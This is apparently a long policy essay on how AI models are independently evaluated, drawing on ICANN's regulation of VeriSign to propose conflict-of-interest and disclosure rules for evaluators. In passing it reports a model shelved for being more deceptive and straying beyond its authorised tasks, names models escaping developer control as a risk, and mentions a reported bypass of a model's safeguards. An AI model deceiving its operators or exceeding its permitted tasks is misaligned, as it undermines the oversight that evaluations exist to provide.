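A developer could get a clean report on a flawed model cheaply by hiring evaluators one at a time and stopping at the first one that reports no problems. It would need to hire only two on average. This works better for the developer when the evaluators are more independent. If they all had the same blind spots and made the same false alarms, a second evaluator would flag every model the first one flagged, and the developer would gain nothing by hiring another. A varied group of evaluators therefore protects the public only if the public can see all their reports.

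There is no evidence that a developer has collected reports and hidden the bad ones, but existing arrangements could allow something similar. METR let companies leave its Frontier Risk Report pilot without public notice at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in the report, but readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because it disliked METR's private findings.

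### Four remedies

**Publishing every commissioned report** would cost the least. Developers would enter each evaluation in a public register before testing began, so a missing report would be obvious. Similarly, since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that the researchers did not register at the start. Evaluators could still redact dangerous details, as they do now.

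The duty would give developers a reason to hire fewer evaluators. In the example, about 14 percent of sound models get at least one false alarm from three evaluators, compared with 5 percent from one, so an honest developer that asked for more scrutiny would be more likely to have an undeserved warning on its record. Developers could also avoid the duty by asking for informal advice before anyone wrote a report. The rule would have to cover any outside testing of a model, whatever the developer called it, and would probably need to set a minimum number of evaluators.

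If a third party assigned evaluators, developers could not choose lenient ones. Suppose half the evaluators catch 90 percent of flawed models and the other half catch 50 percent. If developers always choose the lenient ones, a model with a clean report has an 11.6 percent chance of being flawed. With random assignment, the average catch rate is 70 percent and that chance falls to 7.3 percent. It might fall further over time, because evaluators would no longer win work by being lenient.

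Assigning evaluators is difficult because there are so few of them. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Apollo in models that work against their developers, so a random draw between them would make little sense. For some questions, only one or two groups may be qualified. A newly assigned evaluator would also need time to learn the developer's systems and pass its security checks. Developers could fairly reject an evaluator who poses a security risk, but they would need to give the assigning body their reasons. Otherwise, they could use security as an excuse to reject strict evaluators.

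**A levy on developers** would fund a central pool that pays evaluators, as in Gujarat. The cost to the industry would be small. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight developers each need $6 million of outside testing a year and have a combined annual revenue of $80 billion. A levy of 0.06 percent of revenue would cover the $48 million total. The pool could also buy computing power at the ordinary price, so evaluators would not have to rely on free tokens.

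A company with a dangerous model and hardly any customers would pay little under a levy based on revenue. A levy based on the computing power used in training would match the risk better, but outsiders would find it harder to check. Developers would also want a say in how the pooled money was spent, as registrars had over ICANN's fees. A levy would do little good if developers still chose their evaluators, because evaluators would then get a share of the pool only by pleasing them. Someone other than the developer would need to assign the evaluator, and ICANN's rule that payment continues during a dispute would be worth copying.

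**Philanthropic or state funding** already supports much of the field and needs no agreement from developers. Its costs fall on donors or taxpayers instead of the companies that create the risk. It can also make an evaluator dependent on a donor or government instead of on developers. Epoch's page itemises about $50 million in donations, about 96 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, an organisation that relied on it so heavily could close.

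Governments can fund evaluators on a larger scale, and METR already lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters. But a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed may not welcome bad news about them, and a new government can cut the budget. Outside funding also doesn't give an evaluator a right of access to a company. METR can pay its staff without Anthropic's help, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to see unreleased models.

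## Common ownership and when it was forbidden

A company that owns the firm checking its work can influence that firm without paying it fees. Between 1999 and 2010, ICANN both tightened and loosened the rules on common ownership in its domain name contracts. It offered NSI a reward for selling either its registry or its registrar business, withdrew the offer, and banned common ownership only after NSI's owner had sold most of the registrar business anyway. It later let most other registries own registrars.

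### The reward for selling

The November 1999 registry agreement gave NSI the .com, .net and .org registries for four years, until 10 November 2003. Section 23 added four more years if NSI sold "all the assets and operations" of either its registry or its registrar within 18 months. The buyer had to promise ICANN and the Commerce Department that it would not act as both registry and registrar in those three domains, or control companies that together did so.

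ICANN and NSI defined control as holding 25 percent of a company's votes, having the power to elect 25 percent of its board, or being able to direct its management in any other way. They used a looser test for whether a buyer was independent of NSI. NSI could not own a majority of the buyer's equity or control its operations, but it could apparently have kept 49 percent of the shares if most of them carried no votes.

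In early 2001 there were 28.2 million names in the three domains, and the registry charged $6 a year for each, or about $169 million a year. Four more years of running the registries would have brought in about $677 million even if the number of names had stopped growing. This reward was worth less than that to VeriSign, which had bought NSI in 2000, because the registries had costs and VeriSign might have won them again in 2003 anyway. But it was enough to make VeriSign look for a buyer for the retail business.

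### VeriSign keeps both businesses

On 1 March 2001, ten weeks before the deadline for the sale, ICANN published a different deal it had negotiated with VeriSign. People called the existing arrangement Plan A and the new one Plan B. ICANN and VeriSign signed a version of Plan B on 25 May, after the Commerce Department moved the end of the .net contract six months earlier, according to NTIA's *Department of Commerce, ICANN, and VeriSign agreement in principle* (2001).

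| | Plan A, if VeriSign sold the retail business | Plan B, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Retail business | Sold by 10 May 2001 | Kept, in a separate subsidiary |
| .org | VeriSign until November 2007 | VeriSign until the end of 2002, then a nonprofit |
| .net | VeriSign until November 2007 | VeriSign until June 2005 at the latest, then open to bids |
| .com | VeriSign until November 2007, then an open selection | VeriSign until November 2007, then renewal if it met set conditions |

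VeriSign also promised $5 million to the new operator of .org and at least $200 million for research and infrastructure. It would stop charging new registrars the $10,000 joining fee and accept fines for breaching the firewall between its businesses, as long as competing registries faced the same rules (ICANN, 2001).

ICANN told the Commerce Department that competition had developed faster than anyone expected, so a sale was no longer important enough to justify leaving all three registries with VeriSign for another four years. It also wanted to replace a contract that gave VeriSign privileges no other registry had. VeriSign avoided the disruption of a sale and the risk that ICANN or the department would reject the sale as inadequate.

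VeriSign's rivals disagreed about the deal. Elana Broitman of register.com called it "patently unfair" in InternetNews' *VeriSign Stays Whole, Could Win Name Game*. Elliot Noss, head of Tucows, supported it because it did not transfer NSI's retail business to another owner or bring in a new competitor. Selling that business to a separate owner could still have given registrars like his a stronger rival.

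ICANN's advisory bodies mostly complained about the process. The Names Council, which represented groups interested in domain names, voted 15 to 1 to express concern that ICANN had not consulted it earlier. More members reluctantly preferred Plan A than Plan B as then written, but they were less than half of the council. A bare majority wanted safeguards that could end in a forced sale if VeriSign abused its position.

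ICANN answered that it had never adopted a policy on common ownership, so a contract allowing it changed no policy. That was formally correct, since the 1999 agreement had only offered VeriSign a choice. But the contract governed by far the largest registry, so the decision mattered more than many formal policies would have.

The board approved the deal on 2 April by 12 votes to 3, with one abstention (ICANN, *Revision to Agreements with VeriSign*, 2001). Müller-Maguhn, who voted against it, wrote in *verisign agreement adopted* (2001) that the discussion lasted about 40 minutes and that the chairman had rushed it. The drafts had been public for 32 days. ICANN conceded that more time would have been desirable, but VeriSign had refused to move the May deadline. The reward gave VeriSign some leverage, because if ICANN did nothing, VeriSign could sell the retail business and claim its four years.

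Karl Auerbach, who also voted no, explained his reasons on his website, CaveBear (2001). He did not believe the market had become competitive, and described "an ever-more wealthy VeriSign surrounded by a community of under financed dwarfs". He also objected to VeriSign's near-automatic right to renew .com. He thought that ICANN was giving up a major bargaining point and that nothing in the contract would ever bring the $6 fee down.

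Auerbach seems to have been wrong about the retail market, where NSI's retail arm kept losing share to its rivals. He seems to have been right about .com, which VeriSign still runs and where the fee has never fallen below $6. VeriSign did have to compete for the .net contract in 2005, against four other applicants (ICANN, 2005), and won with a much lower price cap than the one for .com.

ICANN may not have given up much chance of replacing VeriSign, though. ICANN itself said that the 1999 agreement already favoured VeriSign in any later selection. Applicants had to show they could handle operations "at the required scale", which perhaps only VeriSign could do, and VeriSign could go to court if it lost.

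### How a seller could evade the clause

During the debate ICANN published a set of questions and answers, *Information on Proposed VeriSign Agreement Revisions* (2001), which explained how VeriSign might sell its retail business under Plan A and still keep many of the benefits. ICANN wanted Plan B, so it had a reason to stress Plan A's weaknesses, but most of them are clear from the text of section 23. A developer that had to sell its in-house evaluation team could use similar methods.

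| Weakness | What VeriSign could have done | What an AI developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared services | Kept engineers and support staff who worked for both businesses, arguing that they weren't part of the retail one | Sell the team but keep the computers, tools and engineers it needs |
| Resale | Sold the registrar, then gone on selling names to the public as its reseller | Sell the team but remain its only customer |
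| Re-entry | Applied for accreditation as a new registrar | Sell the team, then hire another |
| Choice of buyer | Sold to a competing registrar | Sell to a competing developer |

Resale was a real risk. Most people already bought .com, .net and .org names through resellers, and VeriSign's investment bankers had told potential buyers to assume that VeriSign would stay on as a reseller or "partner", so customers might not have noticed any change.

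The phrase "all the assets and operations" was also ambiguous. A buyer might want the part of NSI that supplied resellers but not the part that sold names directly to the public. ICANN was not certain whether VeriSign could then close the unwanted part or whether the buyer had to take it and keep it running.

ICANN and the department could have declared a sham sale invalid and refused the extra four years. They would then have had to prove their case against a company that was still running all three registries.

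Section 23 had these weaknesses largely because it required only one check of VeriSign's ownership, at the time of the sale. A rule that applies throughout the contract prevents re-entry, and it can cover resale and shared services if it lists them.

Plan B also had a weakness, because it relied on a separate subsidiary. ICANN's *Redline of Existing NSI Registry Agreement to Proposed VeriSign .com Registry Agreement* (2001) barred the registry from using its money to help an affiliated registrar, but money paid out to the registry's shareholders or lenders no longer counted as the registry's. A registry that was a subsidiary could therefore pay a dividend to its parent, which could spend the money on the registrar.

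### The 2003 sale and the 15 percent cap

VeriSign sold the retail business in October 2003, although the sale would not earn it an extension. Pivotal Private Equity agreed to pay $60 million in cash and $40 million later under a promissory note, and VeriSign kept 15 percent of the business, according to *VeriSign to Sell Most of Network Solutions*, a Reuters report that Stubbs (2003) copied to a registrars' mailing list.

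VeriSign said it was selling Network Solutions to concentrate on its internet and telecommunications services. An analyst at the research firm Gartner thought the business had been dragging down VeriSign's revenues, according to E-Commerce Times' *VeriSign To Sell Network Solutions, Exit Registrar Business*. These are ordinary commercial reasons, but equal access probably contributed too, because a retail arm is worth less to the registry's owner when it gets no preferential treatment from the registry and has lost half its market.

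After the sale, VeriSign still had a financial reason to want Network Solutions, its former retail arm, to do well. If $100 million was the price of 85 percent, the remaining 15 percent was worth about $18 million. The note was worth more than twice as much, and its value depended on the buyer's ability to pay. A rule that covered only shares would not have covered the note.

The .net agreement of 2005 then barred the registry from controlling a registrar or owning more than 15 percent of one, and .com came under the same limit. Brunner-Williams (2010), in *I slogged through it so you don't have to*, a summary for network operators, calls the 15 percent figure an artefact of VeriSign's separation from Network Solutions. That is plausible, since VeriSign kept a stake of that size. He traces the cap to 2001 contracts for new domains, but ICANN wrote in April 2001 that those contracts let a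 registry own a registrar through a separate subsidiary, so 2005 seems right.

The cap greatly weakened the motive to favour one registrar. In 2001, competing registrars charged an average of just under $15 a year for a name and kept about $9 of it after paying the registry, before their own costs. For each name that moved from a rival, a registrar's sole owner would gain about $9 a year, but an owner of 15 percent would gain only about $1.35, and few companies would risk losing the .com contract for that amount.

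The cap also limited only what a registry could own, and did not stop a registrar from owning a registry. Melbourne IT, one of the five registrars in the 1999 test, helped form the registry for .biz.

### The board changes its mind in 2010

ICANN returned to the question of common ownership as it prepared to admit hundreds of new domain endings. At its Nairobi meeting in March 2010, the board barred registries and registrars from owning any part of each other unless the community could agree on an alternative. ICANN's staff then proposed a 2 percent limit in a draft of the rules for applicants, presumably so that a small shareholding wouldn't disqualify anyone.

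The community could not agree. Brunner-Williams describes a working group of 65 people divided almost equally among three positions:

- Afilias, GoDaddy and others wanted to keep the 15 percent limit, which was easy to enforce.
- Verisign, Network Solutions, NeuStar and others would have allowed full integration, with conditions and serious enforcement.
- Several smaller registrars and some business users wanted no restriction.

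Brunner-Williams was a participant as well as a reporter, representing CORE, which favoured the limit. He feared that registrars would promote the domain endings they owned and neglect the rest.

Salop and Wright had proposed a way for ICANN to avoid a single rule for everyone. They defined significant ownership as an interest of more than 20 to 25 percent, or significant influence over another firm's competitive decisions. A registry or registrar that wanted such an interest would apply to ICANN, which would calculate the applicant's market share. If the share exceeded a threshold of between 40 and 60 percent, ICANN would notify the competition authorities and wait up to 45 days. In a stricter version, if an authority objected, ICANN would wait up to another 120 days while the authority and the applicant tried to settle the matter.

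CRA International's figures for February 2008 show how this would have worked. GoDaddy had 27 percent of names in the main non-country domains, so on that measure it could have bought a registry without notifying the authorities. Salop and Wright preferred to judge registrars by their share of new names, which might have given a different result. Verisign's .com registry alone had 74 percent, well above the highest threshold, and its price cap put it in the only category for which Salop and Wright would accept a flat ban.

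In November 2010 the board reversed itself and allowed cross-ownership for the new domains. Registries that owned registrars had to follow a code of conduct that required them to treat all registrars alike, put the registrar in a separate company with its own accounts, and not use registry data to front-run customers. ICANN kept the power to refer problems to competition authorities, as Salop and Wright had suggested, but it did not adopt their market share thresholds.

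The reversal is defensible because a new ending such as .shop has no established customers to exploit, and a buyer who dislikes its terms can choose another ending. Verisign's .com customers would have to give up their addresses to switch.

### What still applies to .com

The ban still applies to .com. Under the current *COM Registry Agreement* between ICANN and Verisign, which took effect on 1 December 2024, Verisign may not act as a .com registrar or acquire control of, or more than 15 percent of, any accredited .com registrar. Domain Incite, a trade news site, gives the agreement's end date as 30 November 2030.

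Verisign could, however, own a registrar that sold only domain endings other than .com. NTIA's *Amendment Thirty-Five* (2018) stated that the restriction had always been meant to cover only .com, and a 2020 change to the registry agreement wrote that into the contract. Verisign and ICANN would need the Commerce Department's approval to relax the .com restriction, and the department may not unreasonably withhold that approval. NTIA's *com Cooperative Agreement* notes that the restriction "is not standard for other registries".

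The agreement still requires Verisign to give every registrar equal access, including any affiliated with Verisign. This requirement would matter if a registrar, or an investor that owned one, bought shares in Verisign, because the ownership clause limits only what Verisign acquires.

### Who owns the evaluators

AI developers have bought, invested in or hired from several companies that test models.

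In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data and also runs public rankings of AI models. The shares reportedly carry no votes. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. The stake might have met the test for an independent buyer in NSI's 1999 contract, which allowed any stake that was not a majority and did not bring control, but it is more than three times the 15 percent cap. OpenAI and Google, which were Scale customers and compete with Meta, were soon reported to be cutting back their work with Scale, evidently because of the stake.

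In August 2025, Anthropic hired the founders and much of the staff of Humanloop, whose software helped businesses evaluate AI models. Anthropic did not buy the company or its intellectual property, so a rule on share ownership would not have applied, even though the people who knew how to do the work had joined a developer.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for finding security weaknesses in AI applications. Businesses use these tools to test products built on models from many companies, including OpenAI's competitors. Promptfoo mainly supplied tools for customers to run themselves, so the purchase did not remove an evaluator comparable to METR. But a business that uses the tools to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic now relies on software that OpenAI owns.

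Smaller ties are common. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, is also a large investor in Anthropic. Goodfire now studies the internal workings of OpenAI's models, so a company partly owned by Anthropic has access to a competitor's research.

Nonprofit evaluators have no shareholders, but their donors may have invested in developers. Jaan Tallinn, who supports METR, was an early investor in Anthropic, and so was Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which supplies most of Epoch AI's donations. These donors can't collect a dividend from METR or Epoch, and there is no sign that they have tried to soften anyone's findings. An evaluator might still hesitate to publish something that would cost its main donor a lot of money.

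People also move between evaluation organizations and developers. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. The field could hardly function without such moves, since few people learn how companies train frontier models except by working at one. Future jobs pose the greater risk, because an evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to please it now.

### A conflict rule

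A rule on AI evaluators can start from the domain name thresholds. In the draft below, the 15 percent and 25 percent figures come from the domain contracts, and the waiting periods are only suggestions.

1. A developer may not own more than 15 percent of an evaluator that assesses it or its competitors. Non-voting shares count, and so do loans and options to buy shares.
2. A developer may not hold 25 percent of such an evaluator's votes, choose a quarter of its board or direct its management by other means.
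3. An investor that controls a developer, by the same test, may not own more than 15 percent of an evaluator that assesses it. Evaluators publish the names of all large investors and donors with a stake in a developer they assess.
4. Neither the evaluator nor anyone working on an assessment may own shares in a developer.
5. If an evaluator and a developer discuss a purchase, the evaluator stops assessing that developer until a year after the talks end.
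6. Nobody may assess a developer within a year of working for it or discussing a job with it.
7. If a developer sells a testing business, that business's reports on the developer don't count as independent for two years.

The fourth clause has no percentage because developers are much larger than evaluators. If an evaluator owned 0.1 percent of a developer worth $500 billion, its stake would be worth $500 million. If a critical report then delayed a release and reduced the developer's value by 1 percent, the evaluator would lose $5 million, almost as much as a developer's $6 million annual budget for outside testing in the earlier example. A 15 percent limit would be far too high, so Anthropic is right to require evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

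**METR** meets the ownership clauses because it is a nonprofit and has no shares for a developer to buy. It would need to publish Tallinn's stake in Anthropic alongside his support. The sixth clause would be harder to meet. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and if the offer was recent, the draft rule would have removed that person from a study with very few staff. METR instead had a colleague check the work. In a field this small, that may be better than the rule, provided that the evaluator discloses the offer and the colleague has no similar tie.

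**Goodfire** is a harder case. Anthropic supplied only part of a funding round that bought a minority of the company, so Goodfire almost certainly passes the 15 percent test and could assess either developer under the first clause. OpenAI has no known stake, but its reported interest in buying Goodfire could influence the owners far more than Anthropic's small shareholding does. At a price of $5 billion, an owner with 10 percent would have received $500 million. Under the fifth clause, Goodfire could not act as OpenAI's independent evaluator until a year after any talks ended. It could still help OpenAI's researchers, which is mainly what it has agreed to do, as long as nobody presented the results as an independent check.

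A test based on ownership percentage would therefore have missed the most important conflict at Goodfire. The domain contracts could rely on a percentage because a registry's motive to favour a registrar came mainly from its share of the registrar's profits. An evaluator's owners may be influenced by the prospect of a sale, even if it never takes place.

### The case for testing in-house

In-house teams can do things that outsiders currently can't. This is the best argument against taking testing away from developers altogether, despite the many conflicts that ownership creates.

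In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

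In-house staff can test a model during training without first negotiating access. They can also find out how the company trained it, which helps them work out why a fault appeared and whether a repair removed the cause. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, at most nine weeks after news of the decision. METR's study at Anthropic took eleven weeks. It was a different kind of investigation, but a developer that had to wait that long after every change to a model would have a strong incentive to ask for less testing.

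The company's management can also stop a release the same day. OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors cover what they may examine and publish, and the published terms don't let any of them block a model. An outside evaluator that found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra could have reported them to OpenAI and perhaps, after redactions, to the public, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to release the model.

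The GPT-6.1 case can't show how often in-house warnings succeed. People heard about this one because OpenAI acted on it. If managers had released the model despite the test results, outsiders might never have learned of the warning. OpenAI also set the standards that the model failed, and could lower them for the next model.

A version of the earlier example shows why developers should keep both in-house and outside testing. In this version, 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. The in-house team catches 80 percent of the flawed models because it knows more, while an independent outside evaluator catches 50 percent. Each wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound models. The outside evaluator's warnings always stop a release, but in some rows of the table managers overrule half of the in-house team's correct warnings and half of its mistaken ones.

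| Who tests | Flawed models released | Chance that a released model is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team, always obeyed | 40 | 5.0% |
| In-house team, overruled half the time | 120 | 13.3% |
| Outside evaluator alone | 100 | 11.6% |
| Outside evaluator and in-house team, always obeyed | 20 | 2.7% |
| Outside evaluator and in-house team, overruled half the time | 60 | 7.5% |

The outside evaluator alone does better than an in-house team that managers often overrule, even though the in-house team is better at finding flaws. But using both works better still, because even a team that managers overrule half the time stops 40 flawed models that the outside evaluator would have missed.

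Adding an in-house team that managers always obey also causes more false alarms. An outside evaluator alone holds back 40 of the 800 sound models, and the two together hold back 78. A developer might reasonably object, although it could retest a flagged model before giving up on it.

Replacing the in-house team with outside evaluators would be better than keeping both only if the team made the outsiders' work worse, for example by choosing their tests or persuading them that a fault was unimportant. The conflict rule and the access terms can reduce that risk without closing the team. Selling the team would not solve the problem. Its staff would lose their daily knowledge of the models and their direct contact with the people who decide on releases, and the developer would soon need to hire new testers, much as VeriSign could have re-entered the retail market.

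The history of domain names also supports adding outside evaluators rather than abolishing in-house evaluation. Competing registrars took half of NSI's market while one company still owned both the registry and NSI's retail arm. Outside evaluation should be compulsory for the claims the public most depends on, and in-house evaluation should continue alongside it. The in-house team should also have to give its written warnings to the outside evaluator before a model is released, so that someone outside the company knows when managers have overruled the team.

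## Who has the power to require separation

Someone needs power over the developers to make outside evaluation compulsory. In the domain name case, that power came from a contract. No law explicitly required the government to oversee domain names, according to Congress's audit office (GAO 2000). The Commerce Department relied on its general authority to promote commerce and on NTIA's authority to coordinate the executive branch's telecommunications. These general powers probably would not have let it order a private company to admit competitors, but NSI ran .com under a government agreement that was running out.

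### Why NSI signed

The agreement expired on 30 September 1998, and the two sides extended it by a week. A Network Solutions insider told Tech Monitor that the talks were very intense. The company announced on 6 October that it had agreed to Amendment 11, according to its securities filing (Network Solutions, 1998).

Without an agreement, NSI would still have had its computers, its staff and the .com database, but it could have lost its place in the root list. If the root had pointed to another company's servers, NSI's database would have been worth very little. Under Amendment 11, in the text ICANN posted, NSI needed written direction from a government official before making or rejecting any change to the list on the main root server. The government could also transfer the job of running that server to someone else by instructing NSI in writing.

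The Department of Commerce had its own reasons to avoid a fight with NSI. Route Fifty's *Network Solutions is still in the driver's seat for domain names* (1998) called the extension necessary because there was no decent replacement. In July 1999 the department told Congress that a failure to agree, followed by a competition for NSI's work, would be "extremely destabilizing for the Internet". It also expected other governments to act against an unsupervised NSI, so NSI could have faced regulators abroad even if it had won in an American court.

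NSI stood to lose both of its main businesses if it was wrong to think it could run .com unsupervised once the agreement ended. A settlement postponed that risk, because Amendment 19 moved the end of the agreement from September 2000 to November 2003.

### What the department could do, and how slowly

| Power | Amendment 11 (1998) | Amendment 19 (1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve terms | Registrars' licence and financial safeguards | The same, plus any sale of the registry |
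| Seek a court order | No specific clause | Yes, to enforce the government's agreement |
| End the agreement early | At the government's convenience, under older clauses | For a breach, after NSI had disobeyed a court judgment for 90 days |
| Replace NSI | Possible when the agreement ended in 2000 | Possible at the end of the term or after termination |

The older clauses had let the government end the agreement without proving that NSI had done anything wrong. In the text of Amendment 19 that ICANN posted, the department gave up that right. If NSI broke a term, the department now had to sue, win a final judgment, send NSI a written demand and wait 90 days before it could end the agreement and look for another operator.

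The department also couldn't sue to enforce ICANN's registry agreement, which contained the detailed duty of equal access. ICANN had to enforce the agreement itself, and it too had to wait 90 days after winning a judgment.

The registry agreement allowed a year for an ordinary selection of a successor. If choosing NSI's successor had taken that long and a lawsuit had taken another year, replacing NSI would have taken about 27 months of a 48-month contract, including the 90 days. The successor would have received the database but not the Shared Registration System software, which Amendment 19 excluded from the handover.

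NSI could have slowed the process further. ICANN's agreement let NSI dispute whether a new policy had consensus support, and sent those disputes to an independent review panel. If ICANN had no panel in place when it adopted the policy, NSI did not have to comply until ICANN set one up. NSI could also challenge the choice of a successor in court as unreasonable. ICANN pointed out in 2001 that no other applicant had that right, and that a lawsuit could significantly delay the handover.

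The department's strongest power was therefore to let the agreement expire. Expiry required no judgment, and NSI had to offer something to get an extension. To terminate the agreement, the government had to prove its case while NSI kept running .com.

### Developers have no agreement to renew

AI developers trained their models at their own expense and own the weights. They don't hold the weights under a government agreement that will expire, and no government controls a list that customers' computers must consult to find a developer's model.

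Governments also can't replace a developer as the Commerce Department could have replaced NSI. If another company had taken over the .com database, existing .com addresses would have kept working. If a government bans a model, customers lose access to it because nobody else has the weights. Banning a model to punish its developer for, say, refusing to let an evaluator interview its staff would therefore also harm the model's customers.

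| Source of power, late 2026 | What it can require of evaluation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Nothing; developers may offer the government early access | Voluntary |
| US export controls | Possibly an evaluation, as a condition of a licence | Doubtful legal basis |
| California and New York law | Published safety frameworks and test results | No duty to hire an outside evaluator |
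| EU AI Act | Evaluation by the European Commission or experts it appoints | A power to investigate, not a routine check |
| Government purchasing | Whatever the buyer puts in the contract | The developer can refuse the sale |
| Cloud and insurance contracts | Whatever the parties agree | The supplier wants the developer's business |

Illinois, with its compulsory outside audit, is the American exception.

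### The June order and the export control letter

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

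The order gives METR and other private evaluators no role. It also concerns only hacking, so a model that deceived its operators but was only mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which considers the framework voluntary in name only. It was still secret in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

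By then the government had shown that it could stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone and restored them on 1 July.

Commerce used a rule that lets it notify a company by confidential letter that a particular kind of export needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was weak. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from listed countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Export law also restricts the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who sends Claude a question receives an answer, not the weights. Regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

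Commerce could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

Commerce could in principle demand an outside evaluation before granting an export licence, but it did not do so in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the order was apparently prompted by an Amazon report about a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and found no formal test or agreed threshold behind it. The order's definition of foreign nationals also included organisations not incorporated in the United States, so read literally, it would have stopped Britain's AI Security Institute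 from testing either model.

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made approval compulsory without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But developers complied without waiting for a court. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

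Although the government's legal position was uncertain, NSI had also settled because it had so much to lose. But Amendment 11 was public, so competitors could read its dates and duties. In 2026 the government used a confidential letter and an unpublished framework, so an evaluator can't cite a term in either that gives it a right of access.

### State and European law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish information. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that both states already require safety frameworks and reports on models' abilities and risks. California also requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

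The European Commission has much stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including the source code. It can carry out these evaluations when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.

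Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Unlike the Commerce Department in 1999, the Commission doesn't have to win a lawsuit first, though the developer can challenge its decision in court.

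When the Commission appoints the experts, the developer has no say in who evaluates its model. A voluntary arrangement can't guarantee that separation. But the power is meant for investigations, and most models may never be investigated. The Commission has also obtained access by agreement. On 1 June, two months before its enforcement powers began, it confirmed that Anthropic would give it access to Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026).

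### Buyers, cloud companies and insurers

Governments also buy AI, and could refuse to buy a model that no independent body had evaluated. The effect would depend on how much the developer needs the sale. A developer that earned $400 million of its $40 billion in revenue from federal contracts, for example, could refuse the condition and lose only 1 percent of its revenue. Developers would have more reason to accept the condition if banks, hospitals and foreign governments adopted it too.

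Cloud companies have more leverage because developers need their computers and sell models through their platforms. Amazon could refuse to offer a Claude model on Bedrock until it saw an independent report. But Amazon has invested in Anthropic and earns money when customers use Claude, so it would also lose money from any delay. Amazon's apparent part in the events of June shows that a cloud company may still report a fault.

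An insurer would have a more direct interest in finding flaws, since it pays when something goes wrong. It could make an outside evaluation a condition of cover, as a lender may require a survey before financing a house. But it would care only about losses a court might make the developer pay, up to the limit of the policy. If the policy covered $500 million, a $50 billion disaster would cost the insurer no more than a $500 million one. Insurers would therefore have little reason to fund a search for the rarest and worst flaws.

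### Two bills for Congress

Federal law could decide who evaluates frontier models and on what terms. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of their June draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which included independent verification organisations (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

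On 16 October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in confidence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the two.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates? | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
| Who licenses them? | A federal scheme with standards | Nobody; they certify themselves and register with Commerce |
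| Who can block a model? | States and courts keep some power to suspend one | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| What happens to state laws on frontier AI? | Federal law overrides many of them | The same |

Under Anthropic's draft, a developer's payment to an evaluator could not depend on the result, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it showed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

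Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that the bill would override state laws without creating federal rules that could change with the technology.

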